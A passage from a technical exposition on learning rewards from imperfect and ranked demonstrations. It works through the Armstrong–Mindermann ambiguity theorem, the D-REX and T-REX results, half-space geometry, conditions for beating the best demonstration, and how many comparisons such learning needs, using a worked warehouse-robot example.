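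Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a function that takes a reward and outputs a policy, so it captures all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behavior if the planner, given that reward, outputs the policy the person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state, so more recordings couldn't help.

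They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward.

They then use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how serious this is. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its regret (another name for the suboptimality gap) under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Comparing a reward R with its negative, −R, shows why. A policy's regret under R is its distance from the best return, and its regret under −R is its distance from the worst return under R. The two add up to the whole range of returns, so at least one of them is half the range or more. In the warehouse the range is 2.2, so every policy has a regret of at least 1.1 for either the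 courier or the saboteur.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other kinds of ambiguity, but they are less serious. Some, such as the scale of the reward, are harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that the learner can resolve others by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. This depends on the agent being optimal. If the planner could be anything, every reward remains possible even after the learner has watched the agent in many environments.

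The theorem covers all planners, including absurd ones, so it doesn't show that any particular reasonable assumption about people would fail. A learner still needs some assumption about people, but a modest one might be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann say the theorem is no reason to despair about learning from imperfect people.

### Does preferring simple explanations help?

A planner that ignores its reward is a contrived explanation. The usual way to exclude contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they compare the true explanation with alternatives like these:

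| Planner | Reward | What a learner maximizing the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behavior | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Copy the demonstrator |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | Avoid what the demonstrator does |
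| Reverses the reward's sign, then plans as the real person does | The negative of the true reward | The opposite of what the person wants |

The first three explanations are almost as simple as any compatible explanation can be. Every compatible explanation contains enough information to produce the person's behavior, since running its planner on its reward produces that behavior. A program that produces the behavior needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three explanations. The fourth differs from the true explanation only by two sign changes that cancel out, so it is about as simple.

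These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, one where operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

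Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the first three, but they support this with informal arguments, not a proof. A correct account of a person's planning would have to include the exact size of each bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people from different cultures judge rationality differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes.

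The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. People's behavior is complicated too, so a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce it, especially if the behavior really comes from goals and imperfect planning. The same reasoning seems to apply to physics. A "law" that lists every event in the universe's history fits the data as well as real laws and initial conditions do, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature. Defenders of the argument can reply that a physicist mostly needs correct predictions, which both descriptions provide, while the learner needs the reward itself.

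The fourth explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true explanation is the simplest, its mirror image is longer only by the code for two sign changes. Which of the two is shorter could depend on the choice of programming language, so a learner can't rely on that difference to distinguish the courier from the saboteur.

An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows how information about a person's decision procedure could separate a reward from its negative. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely holding would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be calling because his confidence convinces her that she will lose. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.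 Inspecting her decision procedure could reveal which goal she has, provided that the inspector understood what its parts meant.

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. For a learning robot, the equivalent could be knowledge of which features are good or bad, a correct model of the demonstrator's noise, or a limit on how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

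Ranking demonstrations is itself behavior, so the learner also has to assume that whoever ranked them put the better ones higher. A saboteur posing as a courier could reverse the list.

### Improvement without a guarantee

A learner with only unranked demonstrations can still outperform the demonstrator, either by luck or because its method makes an assumption that happens to be true.

Behavioral cloning can remove a demonstrator's mistakes only if they are scattered, and the recordings don't show whether a common action is right or wrong. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and at each one the demonstrator chooses the right action 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The demonstrator completes all ten steps correctly in only about 3% of attempts, but a clone that always takes the demonstrator's most common action gets every step right. If the demonstrator instead makes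 the same mistake 70% of the time, that clone makes it every time and does worse than the demonstrator. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a clone can outperform the demonstrator, but they expect it to do only slightly better, and only when the mistakes are roughly uniformly random.

Brown and colleagues report two cases in which a method without rankings beat the best demonstration. On Q\*bert, cloning scored 1,014 and the best demonstration scored 850. This may have been luck, since the clone's scores had a standard deviation of 721 and the table reports the best of three training runs. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, generative adversarial imitation learning scored 2,700, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration and 2,072 for D-REX. That difference is too large to dismiss as luck, and Brown and colleagues don't explain it. The imitation signal may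 have worked as a bonus for staying upright, which is much of the task in Hopper.

The two imitation methods were each tested on nine tasks and beat the best demonstration only in these cases. In the T-REX experiments on eight Atari games, a cloning method that used only observations scored below the average demonstration in every game. Generative adversarial imitation learning beat the average demonstration in one game and never beat the best one.

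In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues write that existing methods have a "critical flaw", an inability to significantly outperform the demonstrator. Their experiments largely support this claim, but it is a generalization about methods that copy the demonstrator or try to make the demonstrator look nearly optimal, not a theorem about every possible learner. The D-REX paper more carefully describes such methods as "typically" unable to outperform the demonstrator.

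The D-REX paper also makes the stronger claim that earlier work has proved it impossible to recover the correct reward from observations alone, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. For suboptimal demonstrators, it cites Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem supports the claim as long as the learner makes no assumption about the planner. For optimal demonstrators, the claim needs a qualification, which Brown and colleagues provide by citing Amin and Singh's result about observing an agent in many environments.

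Neither version rules out a learner outperforming the demonstrator, because a learner can do that without the correct reward. Many wrong rewards lead the warehouse robot to P. But the learner can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether its reward is one of them.

D-REX could outperform unranked demonstrations because it assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that adding random actions makes the behavior worse. Brown and colleagues call this a weak assumption, and it held in their tests, but it can be false. In the warehouse, if acting at random meant picking one of the four policies by chance, the random robot's return of 0.5 would exceed the average demonstration's 0.2, and a ranking that put the demonstrator first would be backwards.

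## How a ranking narrows the possible rewards

The four warehouse recordings could have come from a clumsy courier or a clumsy saboteur. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two, but a single comparison does. Suppose someone who shares the courier's goals watches the recordings and judges demonstration 4 better than demonstration 3, written 4 ≻ 3. The courier's weights (0.6, −0.4) give demonstration 4 a return of 0.6 and demonstration 3 a return of 0.4, which matches this ranking. The saboteur's weights (−0.6, 0.4) give −0.6 and −0.4, which reverses it. A strict comparison always rules out a reward, its negative, or both.

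The analysis below assumes that all comparisons are correct and that the true reward is linear in the features.

### Comparisons as half-spaces

Under a linear reward, a demonstration's return is w·Φ, so i ≻ j means that w·Φᵢ is greater than w·Φⱼ, or

w·(Φᵢ − Φⱼ) > 0

The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality are those at less than 90 degrees to the difference Φᵢ − Φⱼ. They form a half-space with a flat boundary through the origin. The zero reward lies on that boundary, so a strict ranking excludes it, as Brown and colleagues note. By contrast, requiring the average warehouse demonstration to be optimal left only the zero reward.

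A ranking is a set of comparisons, so the rewards consistent with it are those in the intersection of the half-spaces. Only comparisons between neighbors in the ranking add constraints. If 4 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 1, then 4 ≻ 1 follows, because the difference between demonstrations 4 and 1 is the sum of the other two differences.

For the warehouse robot, let a be the weight on delivering and b the weight on colliding. Suppose the learner first has a ranking of three demonstrations, 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1. Demonstration 4 has one more delivery and one more collision than demonstration 3, so the first comparison requires a + b > 0. Demonstration 3 has one more delivery than demonstration 1 and the same number of collisions, so the second comparison requires a > 0.

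With two weights, an angle can describe the direction of the weight vector. A reward at 0° gives credit only for deliveries, one at 90° gives credit only for collisions, and those at negative angles penalize collisions. The true weights are at about −34°. The first comparison allows directions from −45° to 135°, and the second allows −90° to 90°. Together they leave −45° to 90°, which is 135° of the possible 360°.

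Demonstration 2 ranks between 3 and 1. It has the same deliveries as demonstration 3 and one more collision, so 3 ≻ 2 requires b < 0, which means that collisions lower the reward. The remaining comparison, 2 ≻ 1, adds no new constraint, because those two demonstrations differ by one delivery and one collision, just like 4 and 3. The full ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 leaves directions from −45° to 0°, a range of 45°.

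### A ranking compared with an optimal demonstration

Two propositions in the D-REX paper compare what a learner can infer from an optimal expert with what it can infer from a ranking.

Proposition 1 comes from Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*. An agent starts in one state and has three actions, a, b and c, which lead to three different states. The expert chooses a, which is the best action. Action b is far worse than c, but the expert never takes either, so its behavior reveals nothing about the difference. A learned reward of 1 for the state that a leads to and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal and treats b and c as equally bad. A ranking that puts the expert's trajectory first, c's second and b's third forces the learned reward to put the three states in the right order. (The proof in the D-REX paper swaps the labels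 of the two worse trajectories partway through, which doesn't affect the argument.)

The unranked reward doesn't distinguish b from c, which does no harm while a is available. Brown and colleagues consider what happens if the environment changes so that a leads to the same state as b. The unranked reward then gives every action 0, so the agent might choose any of them, while an agent using the ranked reward chooses c.

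Proposition 1 only shows that such cases exist. Its expert is already optimal, so the example can't show a learner outperforming its demonstrator. The ranking also fixes only the order of the rewards. Learned rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 would satisfy it, although the true difference between b and c is very large.

Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of the set of consistent weight vectors with length at most 1. They prove in Proposition 2 that a total ranking of all the policies in a class leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal. Knowing that a policy is optimal means knowing that it is at least as good as each of the others. A total ranking includes those comparisons and more, and each extra comparison intersects the set with another half-space, which can't enlarge it.

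The inequality isn't strict, so a ranking may add no information. Suppose the warehouse robot could only stand idle, follow P, or toss a fair coin to choose between the two. The ranking puts P first, the coin toss second and idling last. Both comparisons require 4a + 2b > 0, which already follows if P is known to be optimal.

With the original four policies, knowing only that P is optimal leaves reward directions from about −63° to −18°, a range of 45°. The total ranking P, Q, idle, S narrows this to −45° to −27°, a range of 18°.

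The proposition doesn't directly apply to a learner with suboptimal demonstrations, which has neither the optimal policy nor a ranking of every policy. The amount of ambiguity is also an incomplete measure, because it matters which rewards remain as well as how many. Knowing that P is optimal and ranking the four poor demonstrations each leave a 45° range of rewards. Every reward in the first range leads the robot to P, but some in the second lead it to Q.

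### When a policy is certain to beat the best demonstration

The learner wants to beat the best demonstration whichever consistent reward is the true one. This can mean two things. Condition (a) concerns a single policy:

**Condition (a):** the policy has a higher return than the best demonstration under every consistent reward.

Let g be the policy's feature counts minus those of the best demonstration. Under reward weights w, the policy's gain over that demonstration is w·g. The ranking implies only that w·d > 0 for each pair of neighboring demonstrations, where d is the better one's feature counts minus the worse one's. When do these inequalities imply that w·g > 0?

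Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives the answer. If at least one reward is consistent with the ranking, condition (a) holds exactly when g is a nonnegative combination of the ranked differences,

g = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + …

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. One direction is immediate, because a sum of positive numbers with nonnegative multipliers, not all zero, is positive. For the other direction, picture all the nonnegative combinations as a cone. If g is outside the cone, a flat boundary through the origin separates the two. The vector perpendicular to that boundary gives a reward under which no ranked difference is negative but g is. If some of the comparisons are only tied under this reward, moving it slightly toward a strictly consistent reward breaks the ties and leaves g negative. So there is a consistent reward under which the policy does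 worse than the best demonstration.

The ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 has differences (1, 1) and (1, 0). Policy Q has counts (5, 5) and demonstration 4 has (3, 3), so g is (2, 2), which is twice the first difference. This means Q improves on demonstration 4 in the same way that demonstration 4 improves on demonstration 3, but by twice as much. Q therefore beats the best demonstration under every reward consistent with the ranking.

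The ranking does not guarantee that P, the truly best policy, is better than demonstration 4. P's difference from demonstration 4 is (1, −1), and no nonnegative combination of (1, 1) and (1, 0) has a negative second entry. The ranking does not rule out that collisions are good, in which case P could be worse than demonstration 4.

Condition (a) closely resembles necessary preference, a concept from multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options that differ in several respects. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, start from a few comparisons a person has made and consider every additive scoring rule that agrees with them. One option is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as high under all of these rules. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*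 (2012) calls it possibly preferred if it scores at least as high under at least one of them. Apart from the treatment of ties, condition (a) requires the policy to be necessarily preferred to the best demonstration.

Belahcene and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two offices. One is large and cheap but has a long commute and no gym, and the other is small and expensive but close, with a gym. The person makes three comparisons, all between other, hypothetical offices. Working through the example by hand shows that the large office's advantage is at least the margin of one comparison plus twice the margin of each of the other two. The person must therefore prefer the large office, despite never having compared the two real ones. The multipliers 1, 2 and 2 correspond to the λs.

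To check condition (a) without finding the λs directly, a computer can search the consistent rewards for the one least favorable to the policy. This search is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes this approach for pairs of options, with separate programs for necessary and possible preference.

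### When any consistent reward is good enough

A learner could check every policy against condition (a), but a typical one doesn't. It finds one reward that fits the ranking, then trains a policy on it. This learner needs a stronger guarantee:

**Condition (b):** every policy that is optimal for some consistent reward beats the best demonstration under every consistent reward.

If (b) holds, a learner that perfectly optimizes any consistent reward is sure to beat the best demonstration. Condition (b) implies that some policy satisfies (a), but a policy can also satisfy (a) when (b) fails.

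The three-demonstration ranking is such a case. The table gives the best policy for each direction of the weights and the share of the consistent directions that lead to that policy.

| Direction of weights | Best policy | True return | Share under 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | Share under 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° to −18° | P | 1.6 | 20% | 59% |
| −18° to 63° | Q | 1.0 | 61% | 41% |
| 63° to 90° | S | −0.6 | 20% | 0% |

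About a fifth of the reward directions consistent with the ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 lead the robot to S, which has a lower true return than any demonstration. For example, the weights (0.1, 0.9) rank the three demonstrations correctly but strongly reward collisions. Although Q is certain to beat the best demonstration, a learner that picks an arbitrary consistent reward might end up with a policy worse than every demonstration.

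The learner can't detect this by scoring its policy with the reward it chose. Under the weights (0.1, 0.9), S has a return of 5.7 and demonstration 4 has 3.0, so S looks much better. But this check always succeeds, because demonstration 4 is achievable and the optimal policy for a reward scores at least as high under that reward as any achievable behavior. The policy also needs to do well under the other rewards consistent with the ranking. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) describes the same problem in decision analysis, where two value functions that both fit a person's stated comparisons can imply opposite preferences between other options.

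Adding demonstration 2 narrows the consistent directions to those from −45° to 0°, all of which lead to P or Q. The ranked differences include (1, 1) and (0, −1). Q's difference from demonstration 4 is still twice (1, 1), and P's difference of (1, −1) can now be written as (1, 1) plus twice (0, −1), so both policies satisfy condition (a). A reward on the border between P and Q might lead to a mixture of them, which also satisfies condition (a). Condition (b) therefore holds, and the learner can safely use any consistent reward.

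The full ranking doesn't determine the reward. A learner can satisfy it with weights that make a collision almost as bad as a delivery is good, or with weights that make collisions hardly matter. But the ranking still gives a much stronger guarantee here than Theorem 1. On the line of learned weights from the true ones to (1, 0), Theorem 1 guaranteed an improvement on the average demonstration for less than a tenth of the line. Every point on that line except (1, 0) is consistent with the full ranking, so condition (b) guarantees an improvement on the best demonstration at all of those points.

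For this stronger guarantee, conditions (a) and (b) assume that the features fully capture the true reward, whereas Theorem 1 allows for parts they miss. Condition (b) also requires the learner to know which policies are achievable. This is easy with four policies, but a real environment can have a huge number of policies that are optimal for some reward, so checking them all may be impractical.

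### How much better

A policy that satisfies condition (a) may improve on the best demonstration by very little. Q's gain over demonstration 4 is 2(a + b). This is 0.4 under the true weights, but only 0.04 under the weights (0.51, −0.49), which also fit the full ranking. Weights closer to (0.5, −0.5) make the gain as small as we like. Q therefore improves on demonstration 4 under every reward that fits the ranking, but the ranking does not guarantee any fixed amount of improvement.

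Gains under different rewards can be compared only if the rewards share a common scale. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, as the true weights do. Under the full ranking, a is positive and b is negative, so a − b = 1. P's gain over demonstration 4 is also a − b. P therefore gains exactly 1.0 under every reward consistent with the ranking, even though the learner doesn't know the ratio of a to b.

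A ranking that states margins can turn a bare improvement into one of a known size. Suppose the person ranking the demonstrations says that 4 is better than 3 by at least 0.2. Q's gain is twice the difference between those two demonstrations, so it is at least 0.4. In general, if g = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … and comparison k has a margin of at least mₖ, the policy's gain is at least

λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂ + …

Under the full ranking, the multipliers for P are 1 on the difference between 4 and 3, and 2 on the difference between 3 and 2. The true margins are 0.2 and 0.4, so the gain is 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.0, the same as before.

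A margin can take the place of a demonstration. The ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 allowed S, but suppose the learner also knows that 3 beats 1 by at least 0.6, its true margin. Those demonstrations differ by one delivery, so a is at least 0.6. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so b is between −0.4 and 0.4. The robot would choose S only if b were more than twice a, which is now impossible. P gains at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over demonstration 4, and Q gains at least 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. Condition (b) therefore holds without demonstration 2. Any stated margin above 0.5 would have been enough.

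These calculations require the person to state margins on the same scale as the weights. Saying that one run is "much better" than another doesn't give the learner a number it can use this way, and overstating a margin could exclude the true reward.

Kim and colleagues also treat margins as linear constraints on the reward. They show that under every reward that satisfies the constraints, the returns of the best and worst policies differ by at least the sum of the margins along a chain of comparisons. For the four warehouse demonstrations, this sum is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, compared with a true range of 2.2. The result rules out constant and nearly constant rewards, which provide little guidance for training. But it doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement, because it concerns the range of returns over all policies, not the return of the learned policy.

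### Choosing one reward

Whether or not condition (b) holds, some of the consistent rewards produce better policies than others. T-REX and D-REX choose a reward by fitting a probability model to the comparisons, which also allows for some of them being wrong. Other methods use a geometric rule.

Castro and colleagues choose the reward that separates the demonstrators most clearly. They sort the demonstrators into ranks, with ties allowed, and look for a reward weight vector of length at most 1 that leaves a gap between the scores of each rank and the next. They maximize the sum of these gaps, minus a penalty for any demonstrator whose score falls on the wrong side of a gap.

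They tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid in which even rows gave more reward than odd rows, a difference that the optimal policy's behavior didn't reveal. The learner received four ranks of behavior, from the optimal policy down to one that avoided the good rows. The reward it learned correctly favored even rows, and the resulting policy consistently outperformed the one from Abbeel and Ng's method by at least 20%. Since the top rank was already optimal, the test couldn't show whether the method can beat its best demonstrator. The evidence is also limited. Castro explains in a preface that NIPS rejected the paper in 2011, that he posted it nearly unchanged because Brown wanted to cite Proposition 1, and that he wouldn't submit it for review in its current form.

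In the warehouse, each rank has a single demonstration, so the gaps add up to the difference between the best and worst demonstrations, 2a + b. Maximizing this sum under the full ranking gives the weights (1, 0), so collisions don't count and demonstrations 2 and 3 score equally. The robot then follows Q and gets a return of 1.0. Maximizing the smallest gap avoids the boundary and gives weights in the ratio 2 to −1, close to the true ratio of 3 to −2. With these weights, the robot chooses P.

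Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrations' average return and the return of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. They apply this rule to rewards that satisfy limits on each demonstrator's suboptimality, but a learner could also apply it to rewards consistent with a ranking. The result depends heavily on the baseline. With the idle robot as the baseline and the ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1, the three demonstrations average 2 deliveries and 2.33 collisions, so the rule puts all the weight on collisions and the robot follows S. The idle robot is a poor baseline because its true return of 0 is only slightly below the demonstrations' average of 0.27. In a language model experiment, Kim and colleagues suggest using the pretrained model as the baseline, which is more plausibly much worse than the demonstrators.

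Another approach considers all the consistent rewards before choosing a policy. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide existing methods into three groups. Some choose any one reward that fits, which Lazzati and Metelli consider too optimistic. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case suboptimality gap, which they consider too cautious and often hard to compute. They prefer the third group, which chooses the policy with the smallest average gap over the consistent rewards.

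The best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so minimizing the average gap means maximizing the policy's average return. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over the consistent rewards equals its return under their average, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. The learner can therefore compute the centroid and train on it.

Suppose the warehouse learner gives equal weight to every consistent direction. Under 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1, the average direction is 22.5°, halfway between −45° and 90°. Averaging therefore leads the robot to follow Q and avoid S, even though condition (b) fails. Under the full ranking, the average direction is −22.5° and the robot follows P.

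The answer depends on how the learner spreads probability over the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even if every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies can be optimal more often than others. In the warehouse, if the learner spreads probability evenly over directions, P is optimal for 59% of the rewards consistent with the full ranking. If it spreads probability evenly over all weight vectors whose absolute entries add up to at most 1, P is optimal for exactly half of them. The average weights are then (1/2, −1/6), and P and Q tie.

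Lazzati and Metelli avoid this bias by limiting the values that rewards induce rather than the rewards themselves. Their averaging principle carries over to ranked demonstrations, but their simple formulas for the average reward don't, because they require a learner that knows the expert's policy and how it relates to the reward. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, the formula gives 1 to the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 to the other actions there. A learner that maximizes this reward repeats what the expert did, which is no use if the expert is suboptimal.

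The learner can also choose the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the best demonstration. This policy is easier to compute than the one with the smallest worst-case gap to the best achievable return, because a fixed demonstration's return is linear in the reward, while the best achievable return isn't. If a suitable linear rule fixes the reward's scale, the problem becomes a linear program.

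With the ranking 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to 1, this rule chooses an even mixture of P and Q. The mixture has counts (4.5, 3.5), so it differs from demonstration 4 by (1.5, 0.5), which equals ½(1, 1) + (1, 0). Its gain over demonstration 4 is therefore at least 0.5 under every consistent reward, and it is 0.7 under the true one. Neither policy alone guarantees as much, because P could be worse than demonstration 4 if collisions are good, and Q could be barely better if collisions are nearly as bad as deliveries are good.

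| Rule | True return under 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | True return under 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent reward | 1.6, 1.0 or −0.6 | 1.6 or 1.0 |
| Largest sum of gaps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest smallest gap | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Largest lead over the idle robot | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average direction | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Largest guaranteed gain | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The best demonstration has a return of 0.6. Under the full ranking, every rule in the table yields a policy that beats it, as condition (b) guarantees. Under the shorter ranking, Q and the mixture are also certain to beat it, because both satisfy condition (a). But only the guaranteed-gain rule is designed to find a policy that satisfies condition (a). The two gap rules and the average-direction rule happen to select Q here, but in another environment they could select a policy that fails the condition.

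## How many rankings are needed

In the warehouse example, ranking four poor demonstrations was enough to make every reward consistent with the ranking lead to a policy better than the best demonstration. Most real tasks have more than two features, and every comparison takes someone's time, so it matters how quickly comparisons narrow the set of consistent rewards.

Brown and colleagues give an optimistic answer in the D-REX paper. By their Corollary 1, a learner can remove x% of the reward ambiguity with

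k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

random half-space constraints, each of which comes from one comparison. Rounded up, that is 4 comparisons for 90%, 7 for 99% and 10 for 99.9%. The number of features, n, does not appear in the formula, so a reward with a hundred features would take no more comparisons than the warehouse reward with two.

### The halving argument

Brown and colleagues start with a finite list of candidate weight vectors. A candidate is false if at least one correct comparison would rule it out. Each pair of trajectories that the true reward puts in order gives one half-space. Let J be the number of false candidates, X the number of half-spaces, and T the total number of eliminations these half-spaces could make, counting repeats. For example, a candidate that 50 half-spaces rule out adds 50 to T.

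A half-space picked at random rules out T/X false candidates on average. The average candidate accounts for T/J of the total, so Brown and colleagues subtract T/J for each candidate removed. If the subscript counts the comparisons made so far, then

Jₖ₊₁ = Jₖ − Tₖ/X

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ − Tₖ²/(Jₖ·X)

Any half-space through the origin covers half of the weight space, so T starts at J·X/2. For example, with J = 1,000 false candidates and X = 200 half-spaces, T starts at 100,000. The first comparison removes 500 candidates. Each accounted for 100 eliminations, so T falls to 50,000. The second comparison then removes 50,000/200 = 250 candidates, the third removes 125, and so on. After k comparisons, J/2ᵏ false candidates remain (Theorem 2), and solving for k gives Corollary 1.

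The argument assumes that the list of candidates is finite, which is harmless because the list can be as long as we like. It also assumes that the learner draws its comparisons at random from all the pairs of trajectories in the environment, that every answer is correct, and that nearly all candidates are false. The number of half-spaces must be so large that using one up has a negligible effect (the exact recurrence has X − k where the version above has X), and each false candidate must be equally easy to rule out.

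Brown and colleagues concede that this kind of random sampling is infeasible in practice, and D-REX doesn't attempt it. They use the result to explain why many ranked pairs should help. But the result has a problem even as an idealization, because the eliminations aren't spread evenly.

### Why the halving stops

A candidate that points in almost the same direction as the true reward orders almost every pair correctly, so very few of the possible comparisons can rule it out. Any comparison rules out the exact opposite of the true reward, because it gets every pair wrong. Early comparisons therefore remove mostly bad candidates, which account for more than their share of T, and the remaining candidates are harder to remove than the recurrence implies.

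With two features, it is easy to work out the correct rate. The following derivation is not from the D-REX paper. Suppose the feature differences between compared trajectories point in uniformly random directions. Take a wrong reward whose direction is at an angle θ from the true one. A comparison rules it out if the boundary line falls between the two directions, which happens with probability θ/180°. The wrong reward survives k comparisons with probability (1 − θ/180°)ᵏ. Wrong directions are spread evenly around the circle, so u = θ/180° is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expected share of rewards left is

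∫₀¹ (1 − u)ᵏ du = 1/(k + 1)

On average, half of the initial ambiguity about the reward remains after one comparison, as Corollary 1 implies, but a third remains after two and a quarter after three. Removing 99% of it therefore takes 99 comparisons, not the 7 that would be enough if each one halved what was left. The tenth comparison removes only an eleventh of what remains after nine.

The full warehouse ranking did better than this average. It left 45° of the 360°, or 12.5%, which happens to match Corollary 1's prediction for three comparisons. But 4 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 2 were enough to reduce the range to 45°, and 2 ≻ 1 removed nothing more.

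A classical result in geometry shows that the slowdown isn't peculiar to two features. The boundaries of k comparisons cut the weight space into regions, one for each pattern of answers that some linear reward could produce. Hug and Schneider (2015), in *Random conical tessellations*, give a count due to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. In the notation used here, the number of regions is

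2 × [C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, n−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The count is exact if the boundaries are in general position, meaning that no special alignment makes some of them redundant, and otherwise it is an upper limit.

For k up to n, the count is 2ᵏ, because every pattern of answers is possible and each new comparison can split every region in two. Beyond n comparisons, some patterns become impossible and the count grows more slowly. With two features, the count is 2k, so ten comparisons make 20 regions instead of 1,024. For any fixed number of features n, the count eventually grows polynomially, like kⁿ⁻¹.

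Hug and Schneider prove that a region chosen uniformly at random covers, on average, a share of the possible reward directions equal to one divided by the number of regions. The learner usually does worse, because the true reward is more likely to lie in a large region than a small one. With two features and k comparisons, the average region has a share of 1/(2k), while the region containing the true reward has an expected share of 1/(k+1), almost twice as much. So if the learner fixes its comparisons in advance and every direction is equally likely to be the true one, the ambiguity can't shrink faster than the polynomial rate in the long run.

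To extend the two-feature calculation to n features, we only need to change the density of the angle θ, which becomes proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ. This gives the following numbers of random comparisons.

| Ambiguity removed, on average | Corollary 1 | 2 features | 3 features | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 99% | 7 | 99 | 21 | 9 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 999 | 69 | 14 | 11 |

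Corollary 1 is far off with two features but nearly right with a hundred. In a high-dimensional space, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the true reward, so a random comparison rules out each one with probability close to one half, much as Brown and colleagues assume.

### What the remaining rewards are worth

Rewards with many features are harder to learn than the last column of the table might suggest, because even the 1% of rewards that survive are nearly perpendicular to the true one. With 100 features and 7 random comparisons, the average surviving reward is about 87° from the true reward and would order a new random pair of trajectories correctly about 51% of the time. Averaging all the surviving rewards gives a direction about 78° from the true reward, which orders about 57% of new pairs correctly.

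A more useful measure of progress is the error rate ε, the probability that the learned reward misorders a new random pair. Reducing ε is a standard machine learning problem. Each comparison consists of a vector, the feature difference between two trajectories, and a label for which trajectory is better. The learner looks for a linear separator, a flat boundary through the origin that puts the two labels on opposite sides.

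Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, prove how many labels this takes. If the examples arrive at random, a learner that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of examples proportional to

(n + log(1/δ))/ε

They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can reduce the number of comparisons needed by more than a constant factor. That number now depends on the number of features, as one would expect, and reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% takes ten times as many comparisons.

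The result requires the feature differences to come from a zero-mean log-concave distribution. This broad family includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution over any convex shape, but not distributions with several well-separated clusters. The result also requires at least four features, a target error rate below one quarter and correct answers, though Balcan and Long extend it to some kinds of noise. They don't give the constant of proportionality, so the bound shows how the number of comparisons grows but not the number itself. The error rate applies to new pairs from the same distribution, so a learner that compares only poor demonstrations can have a low error rate and still order two good policies wrongly.

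### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Random comparisons become wasteful because the learner could already predict most of the results. A learner that can choose its comparisons could instead request only those whose results it can't predict.

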